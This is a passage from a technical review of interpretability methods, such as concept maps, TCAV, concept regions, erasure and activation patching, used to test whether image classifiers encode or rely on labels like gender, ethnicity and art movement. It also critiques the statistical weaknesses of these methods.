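Before rounding, the terms add up to about 0.45 nats. Relative entropy doesn't take into account the units' positions on the grid, so a label whose examples fill two neighbouring units gets the same score as one whose examples fill two opposite corners. Someone has to look at the map itself to see whether the examples form one cluster or several.

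D'Aquin tried three other measures. The first is the inverse of the concept map's entropy, which is high when the label's examples fall on few units. It ignores the base map, so it would also be high for an arbitrary group if the whole dataset fell on few units. The second is the highest F-measure of any single unit, where the F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the unit's examples that have the label) and recall (the share of the label's examples that fall on the unit). If a label's examples were spread evenly over twenty units that held no other examples, each unit would have perfect precision but a recall of 5%, for an F-measure of 0.095. The third is the cosine distance between the concept map and the base map.

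To choose among the four measures, he assumed that a network represents its own target classes better in late layers than in early ones. He wanted a measure that rose from early to late layers, did so in the same way for each class, and gave values that were easy to compare. In a network with two target classes, most of the measures rose in most cases, but only relative entropy behaved consistently for both classes. Its values ranged from 0.039 to 0.52. The evidence for choosing relative entropy is thin because it comes from three layers and two classes. When he repeated the test on a second network, relative entropy met his requirements only broadly, while cosine distance rose through the layers as expected.

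### Painters in a text network

In the first of his two experiments, which used no images, d'Aquin trained a network to predict from a painter's biography whether a major museum shows the painter's work. He took biographies of 23,800 painters from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Only 2,416 of them had work in a major museum, so he trained on those and an equal number of others chosen at random. The network has a layer that turns words into vectors, a recurrent layer that processes them in order, and a fully connected layer. For the first two layers, he averaged the activations over the words to get one vector per biography. The network was right for 72.6% of the painters he held out, compared with 50% for guessing.

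DBpedia also records the painters' nationalities, movements and categories, which he had not used in training. He computed relative entropy for every movement with more than 20 painters and every category with at least 30. The movement the paper calls "abstract impressionism" had one of the highest scores in the fully connected layer but only average scores in the two earlier layers. The fully connected layer comes just before the output, so he suggests that the label may overlap strongly with the network's prediction. Abstract art scored high in the early layers and fairly low in the last, which could mean that biographies of abstract artists use distinctive words that matter little for the prediction.

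The category "painters from Florence" scored higher in the last layer, while "painters from Antwerp" and "painters from New York City" scored relatively high in the first. Many of the highest-scoring categories concern places or personal attributes, such as "American women painters" and "Jewish painters", and few concern the work itself, as "landscape artists" does. D'Aquin finds it plausible that a small network trained on poor data would rely on such crude and possibly biased predictors. But a high score in the first layer may reflect only that a biography contains a word like "Florence" or "realist".

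### Gender and ethnicity in an age estimator

In the second experiment, d'Aquin added a fully connected layer to a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, then trained the network to estimate ages from photographs in UTKFace, a face dataset. Its estimates were off by 6.44 years on average. UTKFace also labels each face by gender and ethnicity, and he used these labels only after training, to build concept maps for six layers.

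He refers to the groups by code number. Both genders scored clearly lower after the second group of residual blocks than elsewhere. Gender 1 generally scored slightly higher than the other, and much higher in the last layer. Ethnicity 2 also stood out in the last layer, which he thinks may mean that it matters for the age estimate. Ethnicities 1 and 4 scored higher after the first group of blocks, so they may be easier to distinguish by simple visual features.

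The ethnicities also had higher scores on average than the genders. D'Aquin writes that this seems to indicate that ethnicity is more important than gender, both visually and conceptually, when the network predicts age. He adds that the dataset could be responsible, for instance if the ethnic groups differ in age. This is a serious possibility, particularly in the last layer. If the map there arranges faces largely by age, a group with more children than average will be concentrated on the children's units even if the network doesn't distinguish ethnicity.

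### How group size affects the score

D'Aquin noticed that the concept maps for French painters looked more scattered than the base maps, and he attributed this to the small number of painters (151). But group size also affects relative entropy, and he does not report scores for random groups of the same size as his labels. Simple arithmetic, which is not in his paper, gives an idea of how large this effect could be.

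If the whole dataset uses all 225 units evenly, every q_i is 1/225, and relative entropy equals ln 225 minus the entropy of the concept map. For a group of n examples, the map's entropy is at most ln n, which it reaches when every example lands on a different unit. The relative entropy is therefore at least ln(225/n). For 20 examples, this minimum is ln 11.25, or about 2.4 nats, even if the examples have nothing in common. Random groups score somewhat higher because some of their examples land on the same unit by chance.

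| Examples in the group | Lowest possible score (nats) | Average score of a random group (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.42 | 2.48 |
| 30 | 2.01 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| 151 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.12 |

On such an even map, a group of 151 painters chosen at random would score 0.80 nats on average. The highest score for the network's own target classes was 0.52 nats. Real base maps are less even, which generally lowers these figures, and measuring by how much would require placing random groups on the actual map.

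D'Aquin's ranking of art movements is therefore hard to interpret. Some movements may have little more than 20 painters, and a small movement could rank above one with 100 even if it is no more distinct in the network's activations. Group size is less of a problem when he compares one label across layers, because the label has the same number of examples in each. A small group would tend to score higher in all three layers of the text network, so size alone doesn't easily explain why abstract impressionism stood out only in the last layer, or why abstract art stood out only in earlier ones. Differences in how evenly the layers use their maps could still explain part of this.

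The comparison of ethnicity with gender has a different problem, because a label that covers less of the dataset can reach a higher score. The UTKFace groups are probably large enough that chance adds little to their scores (about 0.06 nats for 2,000 photographs). If a label covers a share f of the dataset, its examples contribute f × p_i to the base share q_i of each unit, so q_i is at least f × p_i. The ratio p_i/q_i therefore cannot exceed 1/f, and the score cannot exceed ln(1/f). The maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a gender that makes up half of the photographs, and ln 5, or 1.61 nats, for one of five equally large ethnic groups. If the five groups differ in size, their average maximum is higher still. A layer that separated both labels perfectly would thus give ethnicity more than twice the score of gender. We would expect ethnicity to score higher, as D'Aquin found, if the network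 distinguished the two equally well, so the finding does not show that ethnicity matters more for estimating age.

Both problems are fairly easy to fix. Without further training, a researcher can place several hundred random groups of the same size as the label's on the existing map and see where the label's score falls among theirs. Dividing each score by its maximum would make labels of different sizes easier to compare, and drawing random groups with the same ages as the labelled one would address the age problem. Training the map several times would show whether the scores depend on its random starting weights. D'Aquin used a slow but well-established library and planned to move to graphics processors, which the newer library *torchsom* (2025) supports.

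### Average activation profiles

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) compare their labels with random groups. They average each labelled group's activations in a layer and subtract the average over all the groups. The result, called the group's activation profile, shows which feature maps respond more or less strongly to that group than to the others.

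To make the profiles easy to compare, Krug and colleagues draw them like the maps of brain activity that neuroscientists make from scalp electrodes. Each point is a feature map, and feature maps with similar profiles lie close together. The colour is red where the group's average is above the overall average and blue where it is below. D'Aquin's map shows the positions of examples instead of feature maps. Krug and colleagues tried eleven ways of laying out the points, including a self-organising map, which split sets of similar points into several regions because nothing in its training prevents distant units from being alike. Two separate patches for one label on d'Aquin's maps might therefore also be a single cluster that the map has split.

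To test the method on a set of clothing pictures, the researchers deliberately relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in the test data as trousers. The "trousers" that the network got wrong had a profile much like that of the T-shirts it got right, which pointed to the false labels.

Krug and colleagues then applied the method to an early layer of VGG16, using the seven race labels of FairFace and seven random groups of faces. The race groups were clearly easier to tell apart than the random ones, and only "Latino-Hispanic" could be mistaken for a random group. The profiles for "Indian" and "Black" were particularly similar. "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian" resembled each other and "White". Krug and colleagues stress that this does not necessarily make a system built on VGG16 racially biased, and they suggest using the maps to decide which biases to test for.

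They judged the differences between the groups by eye, so the result has no error rate. An average hides how a group's members differ. The profile is the same whether a feature map's activation is 0.1 higher for every face in a group or 1.0 higher for a tenth of them and unchanged for the rest. Comparing group averages is a reasonable way to look for differences, but it cannot show whether the groups form clusters or whether individual faces can be sorted into groups by their activations. Krug and Stober later tested such sorting with their probes.

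### Regions with curved boundaries

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, keep the probe but drop the requirement that its boundary be flat. They give the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Since the final layer uses weighted sums, the classifier can only work well if flat boundaries separate the four animals in the second-to-last layer. But its training doesn't require a flat boundary between striped and unstriped animals.

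With two activations, for instance, the animals could sit at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but none can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The striped and unstriped animals both average to (0, 0), so the vector between the two averages is zero and has no direction. A self-organising map could still separate the two groups. If each animal made up a quarter of the dataset and had a unit to itself, "striped" would score ln 2, the maximum for a label that covers half of the examples.

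Crabbé and van der Schaar define a density for the concept at each point **a** of the activation space. With N positive and N negative pictures, it is

ρ(**a**) = (1/N) Σ_pos κ(**a**, **a**_i) − (1/N) Σ_neg κ(**a**, **a**_j),

where κ is a function that is large when two activation vectors are close together and small when they are far apart. The density is positive wherever the concept's examples are the more common neighbours, and those places may form several separate patches. To avoid comparing every new picture with all the examples, they fit a support vector machine that uses κ, which needs only some of them. The concept activation region is the part of the space where this classifier answers yes.

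Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative training examples per concept and 100 held-out ones. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than flat ones, especially in the last layers. They explain this by Cover's result, since late layers may have too few activations for a flat boundary to separate the two sets. That accounts for the fit to the training examples but doesn't by itself explain accuracy on new ones. They also shuffled the labels to check for chance results, and nearly all the classifiers passed. The exceptions were some bird concepts in two layers of the bird network, where the classifiers also did poorly on new pictures.

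These results are stronger evidence than a relative entropy score that a label is encoded, because they come from examples the classifier had not seen. A large gap between curved and flat boundaries also indicates that the label's examples do not all lie on one side of a plane. But some of the gain may come from the probe itself, because a curved boundary gives it more flexibility. If the network's final layer computes only weighted sums, it can't make the same curved distinction.

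Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose scoring the link between a concept and a class by the share of the class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. Across classes and concepts, this score's correlation with the true share of examples showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the TCAV score. They conclude that their score is more faithful, but the comparison favours it by design. Their score estimates how often a class shows a concept, so it would match the true share if the classifier made no mistakes. The TCAV score measures the class's sensitivity to the concept. A network could recognise crows without responding to the colour of their wings, in which case a low correlation would not be an error.

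### Candidate labels from a knowledge base

All of these tests start from a label, except the clustering of Bäuerle and colleagues, where people name the clusters. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, generate candidate labels automatically. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and examined a late layer with 64 activations.

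For each activation, the researchers collected the pictures that produced at least 80% of its highest value and those that produced at most 20%. The dataset lists the objects in each picture, and they linked these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A logic program then searched the hierarchy for a description that fitted the first set of pictures and not the second. For one activation, it produced the label "crosswalk". The researchers tested this label by giving the network 186 pictures from a Google Images search for the word. The activation responded to 89% of them, compared with 29% of the pictures found with other labels. They counted a label as confirmed if the activation responded to at least 80% of the pictures found with it. Twenty of the 64 activations had a confirmed label, and for 19 of these, a further set of pictures matching the label produced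 significantly higher values than pictures of other things did.

They also tested whether all 64 activations together encode the candidate labels, using classifiers with flat and with curved boundaries. They compared their labels with those from the language model GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, which matches pictures with 20,000 common English words.

| Source of labels | Number of labels | Mean accuracy, flat boundary | Mean accuracy, curved boundary |
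|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | 69 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 0.876 | 0.889 |

Dalal and colleagues point out that the best 22 of their labels average 0.96, but those labels were chosen by their test accuracy, so comparing them with all 22 of CLIP-Dissect's labels is unfair. Curved boundaries gained almost nothing here, although Crabbé and van der Schaar found the largest advantage for curved boundaries in late layers. This may be because Dalal and colleagues look for labels that go with high values of a single activation, and a flat boundary that puts most of its weight on that activation will already do well. A label whose examples are arranged like the stripes in the example above would be unlikely to become a candidate.

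The size of the knowledge base is also of limited help for labels such as gender or art movement. The hierarchy has two million classes, but the pictures are linked to it only through the objects that annotators listed in them. The program can propose "crosswalk" because someone recorded the crosswalks, but it could propose "female person" or "realist painter" only if someone had recorded the gender of the people in the pictures or the artist's movement.

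## Testing whether the classifier uses a label it encodes

A layer can encode gender without the classifier using it. Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and a₂ is positive for photographs of women and negative for photographs of men. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) predicts gender from this layer without error. But suppose the rest of the network computes the score for one class, say "volleyball", as a₁. A photograph with activations (1, 2) then gets a score of 1, and it would still get 1 if a₂ were −2 or 200.

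The probe's weights also don't show whether the classifier uses a label. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives two counterexamples from brain research, where scientists decode a person's response from recorded activity. If a hidden process drives both the recorded activity and the response, the activity helps decode the response without affecting it. And if one brain feature affects the response only through a second, adding the first to a decoder that already has the second doesn't improve it, even though the first is a cause. To find out whether a classifier uses a label, researchers have to change something and measure the output again.

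### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues change the activations by a tiny step along the concept activation vector **v**. Write h_k(**a**) for the score of class k that the rest of the network computes from a picture's activations **a**. The picture's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(**a** + ε**v**) − h_k(**a**)] / ε = ∇h_k(**a**) · **v**.

The gradient ∇h_k(**a**) lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. Since **v** has length one, S(x) is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the concept's direction. In the example above, the gradient is (1, 0) for every picture and the gender vector is (0, 1), so S(x) = 0.

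In most layers the gradient differs from picture to picture, because the layers that follow are non-linear. The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of class-k pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k pictures).

If a small step towards "female" raises the volleyball score for 80 of 100 volleyball pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. Pictures with a derivative of zero don't count, so the unused gender vector scores 0, the same as a concept that lowers the class score in every picture.

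### Testing the score for significance

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a vector, and every vector produces a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore compute the score for each of their 500 or so refitted CAVs and use a two-sided t-test to compare the mean score with 0.5. They accept a concept as related to the class only if the test rejects a mean of 0.5.

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, because running more tests produces more false positives. They divide by two, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. At that threshold, an auditor who tried 20 meaningless concepts on 10 classes, or 200 tests, could still expect about five false positives.

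The test does remove some bad results. In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it rejected a high TCAV score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer. At every layer that passed, "striped" was the most important of the textures.

But with 500 runs the test is easy to pass. If each run gave a score of either 0 or 1, the standard error of the mean would be at most 0.5/√500, or 0.022, and a mean of about 0.55 would be significant. The runs also share their concept pictures. If the women in those pictures stand in brighter rooms than the people in the random pictures, all 500 vectors will include brightness, and a significant result could come from brightness instead of gender.

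*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) replaces 0.5 with the average score of vectors fitted to random pictures. This seems safer, because meaningless vectors may not average 0.5 for every class and layer.

### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues checked the TCAV score in a case where they had another way to find out what a network used. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each one. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the class. In the others, they replaced some captions with random words such as "rabbit". At a noise level of 0.3, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced.

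They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to recognise cabs from the caption, from the rest of the picture, or from both. To find out which, they measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which should be poor if the network relied on captions. Then they fitted one CAV to the pictures of a class and another to the captions, with all the other pixels shuffled.

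For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the picture.

They also tried saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to how a single picture is classified. Fifty people looked at maps for two of the noise levels and judged how important the picture and the caption were. The participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

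This is good evidence that the TCAV score can track what a network uses, but captions are a favourable case. A caption occupies its own strip of the picture, so the researchers could shuffle everything else and get a vector for captions alone. They couldn't isolate a person's gender this way, because it doesn't occupy a separate part of a photograph.

### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. Suppose the fitted gender vector in the two-number example is off by about half a degree, at (0.01, 0.99995) instead of (0, 1). The derivative is then (1, 0) · (0.01, 0.99995) = 0.01 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible. With an equally small error in the other direction, (−0.01, 0.99995), the score is 0.

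If the error comes from the random pictures, its direction should vary between runs. The mean score would then be close to 0.5, and the t-test would correctly show no significant effect. If the error comes from the concept pictures, all 500 runs can give a score of 1 for a label that the classifier doesn't use. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take the size of the derivative into account. Reporting the average derivative next to the TCAV score would be enough to reveal this case.

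A related problem arises when everything after the layer is linear, as it is after the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. The derivative is then **w**_k · **v**, where **w**_k holds the class's weights, and it is the same for every picture. Each vector therefore gets a TCAV score of 1 if **w**_k · **v** is positive and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.8 over many runs at this layer means that 80% of the fitted vectors had a positive **w**_k · **v**, not that the concept matters for 80% of the pictures.

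The TCAV score can also miss a strong effect. For example, a class might consist half of women indoors, at (1, 1), and half of men outdoors, at (−1, −1), with a class score of a₁ × a₂. A small step towards "female" raises the class score for the women and lowers it for the men, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which the t-test treats as no relation. Yet reversing the sign of a₂ would change the class score from 1 to −1 for every picture.

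Nicolson and colleagues looked for misleading scores in networks trained on Elements, a set of generated pictures of simple shapes with controlled colours and textures. One class was "striped triangles", whatever their colour. When every combination of colour, texture and shape was equally common in training, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high as well. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used colour. They attribute the high score to the vector for "red", which had become similar to the one for "triangle". They are probably right that the network didn't need red. But perfect accuracy doesn't rule out that red raised the class score slightly without changing any answers, and TCAV detects only such small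 rises.

They also found that a concept's influence can depend on the layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes for shape were more than 93% accurate in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" seemed to matter for tigers and leopards in one late layer but not in earlier ones.

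To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues computed a consistency score for each pair of concept and class. The score is 1 if the TCAV scores of all layers fall on the same side of the random average and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Only 5.5% of pairs in Elements and 2.1% in ImageNet split evenly, but 23% and 14% scored 0.5 or less. With four layers, a score of 0.5 means that one layer falls on the opposite side from the other three. Nicolson and colleagues sensibly recommend testing several layers, but this doesn't settle which layer to believe when they disagree.

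### Erasing a label from the activations

Instead of taking a small step along **v**, researchers can remove the label from the activations altogether, run the rest of the network and see whether the answer changes. The simplest way is to subtract the part of **a** that lies along **v**:

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**.

In the two-number example with **v** = (0, 1), erasure turns (1, 2) into (1, 0) and leaves the class score at 1. The table compares erasure with the TCAV score for this picture at different levels of error in the fitted vector.

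| Fitted gender vector | Derivative | TCAV score | Class score after erasure (1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0.01, 0.99995) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |
| (−0.01, 0.99995) | −0.01 | 0 | 1.02 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.32 |

Erasure does take size into account, so a small error in the vector changes the class score only slightly. But a large error is as harmful as before. The vector (0.6, 0.8) still separates the genders well if a₂ varies much more than a₁. Erasing it also removes much of a₁, so the class score falls from 1 to −0.32 even though the classifier never used gender. The result of Kumar and colleagues implies that a probe can easily be tilted like this when gender is correlated with another feature.

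With thousands of activations, a second probe can often still find the label after the first direction is gone. Iterative nullspace projection, a method from language research, therefore trains a new probe on what is left, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until new probes do no better than chance. Each round removes another dimension, along with anything else the network stored there.

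LEACE (for "least-squares concept erasure") erases a label in one step, by finding the smallest change to the activations that leaves zero covariance between them and the label. For a yes-or-no label, zero covariance means both groups have the same average activations. This provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting the label, as Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. However, the covariance is calculated from the pictures used to fit the method, so the erasure is only approximate on new pictures.

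The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example of tigers, zebras, lions and cows at the corners of a square, striped and unstriped animals have the same average. LEACE would leave the activations unchanged, so the answer couldn't change even if the following layers relied heavily on stripes. If the answer stays the same after LEACE, the classifier may still use the label in a non-linear way.

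Canizales and colleagues used erasure to explain the answers of three image classifiers: ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions. They searched vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts for the smallest sets whose erasure changes a classifier's answer. For some correctly recognised ships, the answer changed only after they erased both "bay" and "countryside", so an audit that erases one label at a time would miss such a pair.

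They compared LEACE with two other methods. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a mixture of a few concept vectors and leaves out the unwanted one. Their own method makes the activations perpendicular to the vectors of the erased concepts and keeps the strength of all the others. For cars that ResNet18 had recognised correctly, the same search procedure found very different numbers of sets:

| Erasure method | Average number of sets per picture whose erasure changes the answer |
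|---|---|
| Their own | 1,602 |
| LEACE | 167 |
| SPLiCE | 56 |

These searches had time limits and did not cover all possible sets, so the numbers are not estimates of how many sets exist. But all three rows are for the same network and class, and it would be hard to say from these results how much the network relies on any concept.

In VGG19, SPLiCE also often changed the answer when there was nothing to erase, because the rewritten activations differed from the originals, and Canizales and colleagues dropped it for that network. A test that erases "female" therefore needs two controls, one with nothing erased and one with a random direction of similar strength erased. If the answer changes about as often in these controls, the result for "female" is little evidence that the classifier uses that label.

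### Swapping activations between two pictures

Activations with the label erased may be unlike any that a real picture produces. Activation patching avoids part of this problem by copying activations from one real picture into the classifier while it processes another.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether a vision transformer uses the information it encodes. This type of network cuts a picture into patches and keeps a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An additional token, the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from this token. They trained the network to count black squares and rectangles until it was 100% accurate, then took pairs of pictures that differed by one or more objects. If copying a token from a picture with two objects into the network as it processes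 a picture with one changes the answer from 1 to 2, that token affects the answer.

They also trained linear probes to read the count from each kind of token:

| Tokens | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Objects, final layers | Yes, over 90% accurate | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accurate | No |
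| CLS, final layers | Yes, over 90% accurate | Yes |

A probe on the objects' tokens would thus have identified the wrong layers. A patch at the last layer cannot affect the CLS token because the network has no further step in which it could do so. The result for the middle layers is more surprising. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still collecting information from the object tokens at that point, and that each token holds only a rough trace of the total. When the source picture had three objects and the other had one, copying the shared object's token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

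The network and its pictures are far simpler than a photograph classifier and its photographs, and the pattern held in the 20 pairs tested. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on two kinds of text task in Qwen3-VL-8B, a large model that handles text and pictures. One direction in an early layer had a far greater effect under intervention than 100 other directions of the same length. Yet a probe restricted to that direction told the two tasks apart only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Evidently, choosing a direction by how well it predicts a label is not a reliable way to find the one with the greatest effect under intervention.

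### Editing the picture

The other option is to leave the activations alone and change the picture. Say a classifier for "lab coat" gives an average probability of 0.60 to photographs of men and 0.40 to photographs of women. The difference could come from gender, or from the fact that more of the men stand in laboratories. If someone could edit every photograph into a male and a female version that were otherwise identical, the comparison would be fair. Averages of 0.51 and 0.49 would then mean that gender itself accounts for only 0.02 of the gap. This quantity is the causal concept effect:

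effect = average of s(x with the concept) − average of s(x without the concept),

where s is the class score or probability and both averages run over the same original pictures.

Such edits are easiest when the concept has its own place in the picture. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, removed the backgrounds and kept the birds. Averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, accuracy changed as follows:

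| Pictures | Accuracy with background | Accuracy without background |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| Worst combination of bird and background | 75.8% | 85.7% |
| Birds on their usual background | 98.1% | 93.0% |

The networks clearly used the background, because removing it raised their accuracy where it had been misleading and lowered their accuracy where it had helped. The networks had never been trained on birds without a background, so some of the 5.1-point loss on usual backgrounds might also come from the editing itself, but we can't tell how much from the accuracies alone.

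Wang and Lu then combined editing with patching. For each picture, they ran the classifier on the original and replaced the activations at the background's position with those from the edited version, one layer at a time. If removing the background lowers a class score from 10 to 6, and patching at some layer lowers it to 7, patching has removed three quarters of the background's effect. In early layers, patching removed most of the effect. In about 90% of the Waterbirds pictures, it removed little after a certain layer, typically around 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the background had spread to other positions. Someone who patched only the background's position in a late layer would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the background.

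In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) checked TCAV by editing pictures of faces. They trained three networks to classify pictures from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes, as "male" and as "attractive". For each of 26 other attributes, such as "smiling", they blacked out the part of the face where it appears and measured how much the probability of the class fell, averaged over 100 pictures. They ranked all 52 pairs of attribute and class by this fall and by TCAV score, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated.

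| Network | Rank correlation with TCAV, CelebA | Rank correlation with TCAV, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Vision transformer | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The scenes come from a second dataset, COCO-Stuff, with 103 concepts and 20 classes. The poor agreement may not be due to a flaw in TCAV. The fall in probability measures the size of an effect, which the TCAV score ignores by design. Blacking out a mouth also removes more than a smile, and a face with a black patch is unlike anything in the training pictures, so a network might respond to the patch itself. Tokas and colleagues propose their own masking method, which agreed better with these measurements (0.42 to 0.62 on CelebA). They acknowledge that their method's similarity to the benchmark could favour it, and ran a further experiment to address this.

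Masking cannot test a label that doesn't correspond to a region of the image. Tokas and colleagues say their method cannot handle abstract concepts such as lighting or happiness. Gender and artistic movement pose the same difficulty. For gender, researchers can instead use a generative network that produces faces from a list of numbers. They find a direction in which changing those numbers turns male faces into female ones, generate both versions of a face and give them to the classifier.

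This produces a whole face without black patches, but the direction comes from labelled examples, as a CAV does. If the women in the examples wear more make-up and have longer hair than the men, the edit will probably add make-up and lengthen the hair. Any of these changes could then be the reason the classifier's answer changes. Researchers can label the edited faces to check which attributes changed, but only for the attributes they think to label. It is also debatable whether an edit that left hair, make-up and clothes untouched would be a better test of "gender", since people rely heavily on these to judge gender in a photograph.

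## Gender, ethnicity and age in classifiers of everyday photographs

Kim and colleagues introduced the TCAV score and used it to test two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, for sensitivity to gender and race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which Stock and Cisse had earlier found to be highly correlated with one race. Kim and colleagues compared four race concepts, which they called Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian, and found that the race signal was stronger in layers closer to the output. Textures such as "striped" influenced the score for "zebra" in earlier layers.

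The trend towards the output is hard to interpret, because TCAV scores tend to become more extreme there anyway. GoogLeNet only averages and takes weighted sums after its last group of filters, so each fitted vector scores either 0 or 1 at that group, as it does at the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. Earlier layers can give scores in between. Race could therefore influence the "ping-pong ball" score equally at every layer and still get its highest TCAV scores near the output.

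The apron result doesn't depend on such a trend. It probably reflects the training pictures. If most of the people wearing aprons in ImageNet are women, anything in the activations that correlates with women helps to predict the class, but that could be hair or clothing as easily as faces.

### Probes for 126 groups of faces

Krug and Stober wanted to know whether ImageNet classifiers distinguish people by race, age and gender in combination. A system may be biased against women of colour even if it shows no bias against women in general or people of colour in general. They tested VGG16, ResNet-50 and Inception V3 at 43 layers in total, including the input pictures and the class scores.

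Krug and Stober drew on 86,744 FairFace photographs, which are unevenly spread over the 126 groups. For example, 2,972 show white women in their twenties and 22 show Middle Eastern women over 70. They took up to 128 random photographs per group and used 90% of them for training. A group with 128 photographs therefore had about 115 for training and 13 held out, while the smallest group had about 20 for training and 2 held out.

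They shrank the feature maps to at most 8 × 8 in two ways, by averaging neighbouring values and by keeping only every n-th value. Averaging gave lower training accuracy in the early layers. To limit memorisation, they penalised large weights and randomly switched off a quarter of the activations during training.

In VGG16, training accuracy rose with depth until the end of the fourth of five groups of filters and then fell. In ResNet-50, it rose until the last residual block, and in Inception V3 it was very high everywhere except in the input and the last two layers. Held-out accuracy was low throughout. In the layers Krug and Stober show, it did not peak and then decline during training, so training for too long does not explain the gap between training and held-out accuracy. They nevertheless call the groups well linearly separable in all the central layers.

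### More activations than photographs

Comparing the number of photographs with the sizes of the layers helps to judge that claim. A probe had to fit at most 14,490 photographs, since each of the 126 groups had at most 115 training photographs. The table shows how many values the probe had for each photograph in ResNet-50, and how well it fitted the training set when Krug and Stober kept only every n-th value.

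| Layer of ResNet-50 | Numbers per photograph after shrinking (at most) | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 192 | Low |
| First pooling step | 4,096 | Medium |
| Residual blocks, group 1 | 16,384 | Rising |
| Residual blocks, group 2 | 32,768 | Very high from the second block on |
| Residual blocks, group 3 | 65,536 | Very high |
| Residual blocks, group 4 | 100,352 | Very high |
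| Average pooling | 2,048 | Medium |
| Class scores | 1,000 | Low |

By Cover's result, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling when it has more numbers per photograph than there are photographs. Most of the layers with very high training accuracy meet this condition, while the input, the average pooling layer and the class scores do not. The first group of residual blocks also meets it, but training accuracy there was not very high. Many of the numbers in that group are nearly copies of their neighbours, and the penalties on the weights make an exact fit harder.

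The other networks follow the same pattern. In Inception V3, the three layers with lower training accuracy have at most 192, 2,048 and 1,000 numbers per photograph, while the other layers have up to 131,072. VGG16 has up to 32,768, and 4,096 in the fully connected layer that Krug and Stober tested.

The groups are linearly separable in the sense that a flat boundary can separate the training photographs, but 126 groups drawn at random would probably be separable too. Fitting the same probes to shuffled labels would show how much of the rise and fall in training accuracy comes from the size of the layers.

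Held-out accuracy is better evidence than training accuracy, and even a low figure may be well above chance. A probe that guesses among 126 groups is right 0.8% of the time, or for about 13 of 1,638 held-out photographs. An accuracy of 5% would mean about 82 correct answers, far more than guessing would be likely to produce. In VGG16, held-out accuracy also rose and fell across the layers along with training accuracy, so the probes seem to have learned something about the groups that applies to new faces.

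### One probe or three

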